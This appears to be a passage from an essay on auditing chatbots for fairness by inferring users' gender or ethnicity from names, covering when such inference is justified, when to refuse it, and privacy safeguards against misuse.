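| Gender guessed from online photos (illegitimate) | Discrimination by online recruiters | The gender pay gap |

When a recruiter looks at candidates' photos, the guessed labels are closer to what the recruiter sees, even though they do not determine who the candidates are.

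Dong and Wang would allow an illegitimate prediction only if it brought a benefit that nobody could reasonably achieve another way. Measuring a disparity isn't enough of a benefit if nothing will change as a result. An audit of something trivial wouldn't justify the prediction, even if the method were perfectly accurate.

The requirement to consider alternatives is hard for chatbot operators to meet because they can ask their users directly, unlike a researcher who studies actors in old films. An operator would have to explain why a survey wouldn't work, for example because too few members of a small group would answer. Using names only to decide whom to invite to a survey would be easier to defend.

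Dong and Wang also ask analysts to define gender narrowly. For example, a tool might predict "perceived gender based on a résumé", and its developers could survey recruiters to learn which gender they infer from each name. For a chatbot that receives account names, the relevant gender is the one the model associates with the name. An auditor could prompt the model to label each name with a gender, but those labels may not match the associations that influence its advice.

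They prefer cues that people have some control over, such as clothing or a caption, to measurements of the face. They also recommend calculating totals from the predicted probabilities, which avoids making a definite claim about anyone's gender.

Even a careful measurement of this kind misses some discrimination. Dong and Wang argue that inferred gender can reveal traditional sexism, which targets women and femininity, but is unsuitable for measuring oppositional sexism, which targets people who depart from gender norms. They take this distinction from the writer Julia Serano.

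Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, 100 of whom are nonbinary. It succeeds for 40% of the nonbinary users and 80% of everyone else. If a tool that infers gender from names labels half of each group "woman" and half "man", the success rate is 79.6% for both labels. An audit using these labels would show no gap, although the chatbot fails nonbinary users three times as often as everyone else.

A transgender woman may also experience both kinds of sexism at once, and an audit based on names could detect only the disadvantage she shares with other people with feminine names.

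One weakness of this approach is that it doesn't specify who should decide whether the benefits justify the harm. An operator has an interest in approving its own audits when the results might be flattering and rejecting them as too intrusive otherwise. Outside reviewers, ideally including people from the groups that the method misclassifies, could make the decision more credible.

### When to refuse

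Some researchers would rather not infer people's groups from names at all. Lockhart and colleagues measured how unevenly name-based inference tools make errors, and they include refusal among their principles for using these tools. Gautam and colleagues cite this work in concluding that inclusive analysis is possible only when researchers stop using names to infer individuals' gender or ethnicity.

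Gautam and colleagues also argue that a name tool's error rate in a new setting is unknown until someone checks the tool's output against self-reports from that setting. They think nobody should take the results seriously without this check. This is a strong argument against relying on inference alone, but a weaker one against inference by an operator that has a good validation sample.

The case for refusing to infer demographics is strongest when the tool can't recognise the group or when a leak could endanger people. A name table can't identify an operator's nonbinary users, so it can't be used to check how well the chatbot serves them. A leaked list of users who are probably gay could put people at risk in countries that criminalise homosexuality, even if much of the list were wrong. Zaman and Garimella similarly decided not to have a model infer caste.

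An operator that refuses to infer users' demographics can still audit its chatbot by asking volunteers for theirs or by testing the model with synthetic names. According to Dong and Wang, Gautam and colleagues consider it unacceptable to infer real people's gender from their names but marginally acceptable to use synthetic names, which can't misgender anyone. Such tests still rely on stereotypes about which names are feminine.

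Refusing to infer demographics can also be a convenient way to avoid bad news. If an operator neither infers users' groups nor asks about them, it will probably not learn that its chatbot serves one group worse. A refusal is more credible if the operator says what it will do instead.

### Safeguards against misuse and reuse

Publishing only totals limits the harm from individual guesses, but totals can still reveal information about one person. Suppose an operator estimates each user's probability of being Black and reports that the probabilities for a town's 1,000 users sum to 310.0. The next day, one person joins and the published sum rises to 310.9. Anyone who knows who joined can work out that the operator gave that person a 90% probability. Setting a minimum group size wouldn't prevent this, so the operator should also add random noise or limit how often it publishes figures.

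The operator should keep the audit data away from its product and advertising systems to prevent reuse. It should never store the inferred group in the user's account or the chatbot's memory. Only the audit team should have access to the data, and the operator should log every use. Encrypted linkage can let the team compare outcomes without seeing whose they are.

Deleting the inferred labels after an audit protects against leaks, but the company still has users' names, and its advertising team could run the same tool on them. The company therefore also needs a rule against inferring these groups for other purposes, and someone outside the product and advertising teams to enforce it. If the audit team trained its own classifier on users' self-reports, it should also delete the classifier or restrict access to it.

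Deletion also makes it harder to track a disparity over time. An operator comparing two versions of its chatbot can keep the totals from the first audit but has to infer the groups again for the second. It should save the version of the inference tool and the name table it used, which contain no user data, so that a change in the method doesn't look like a change in the chatbot.
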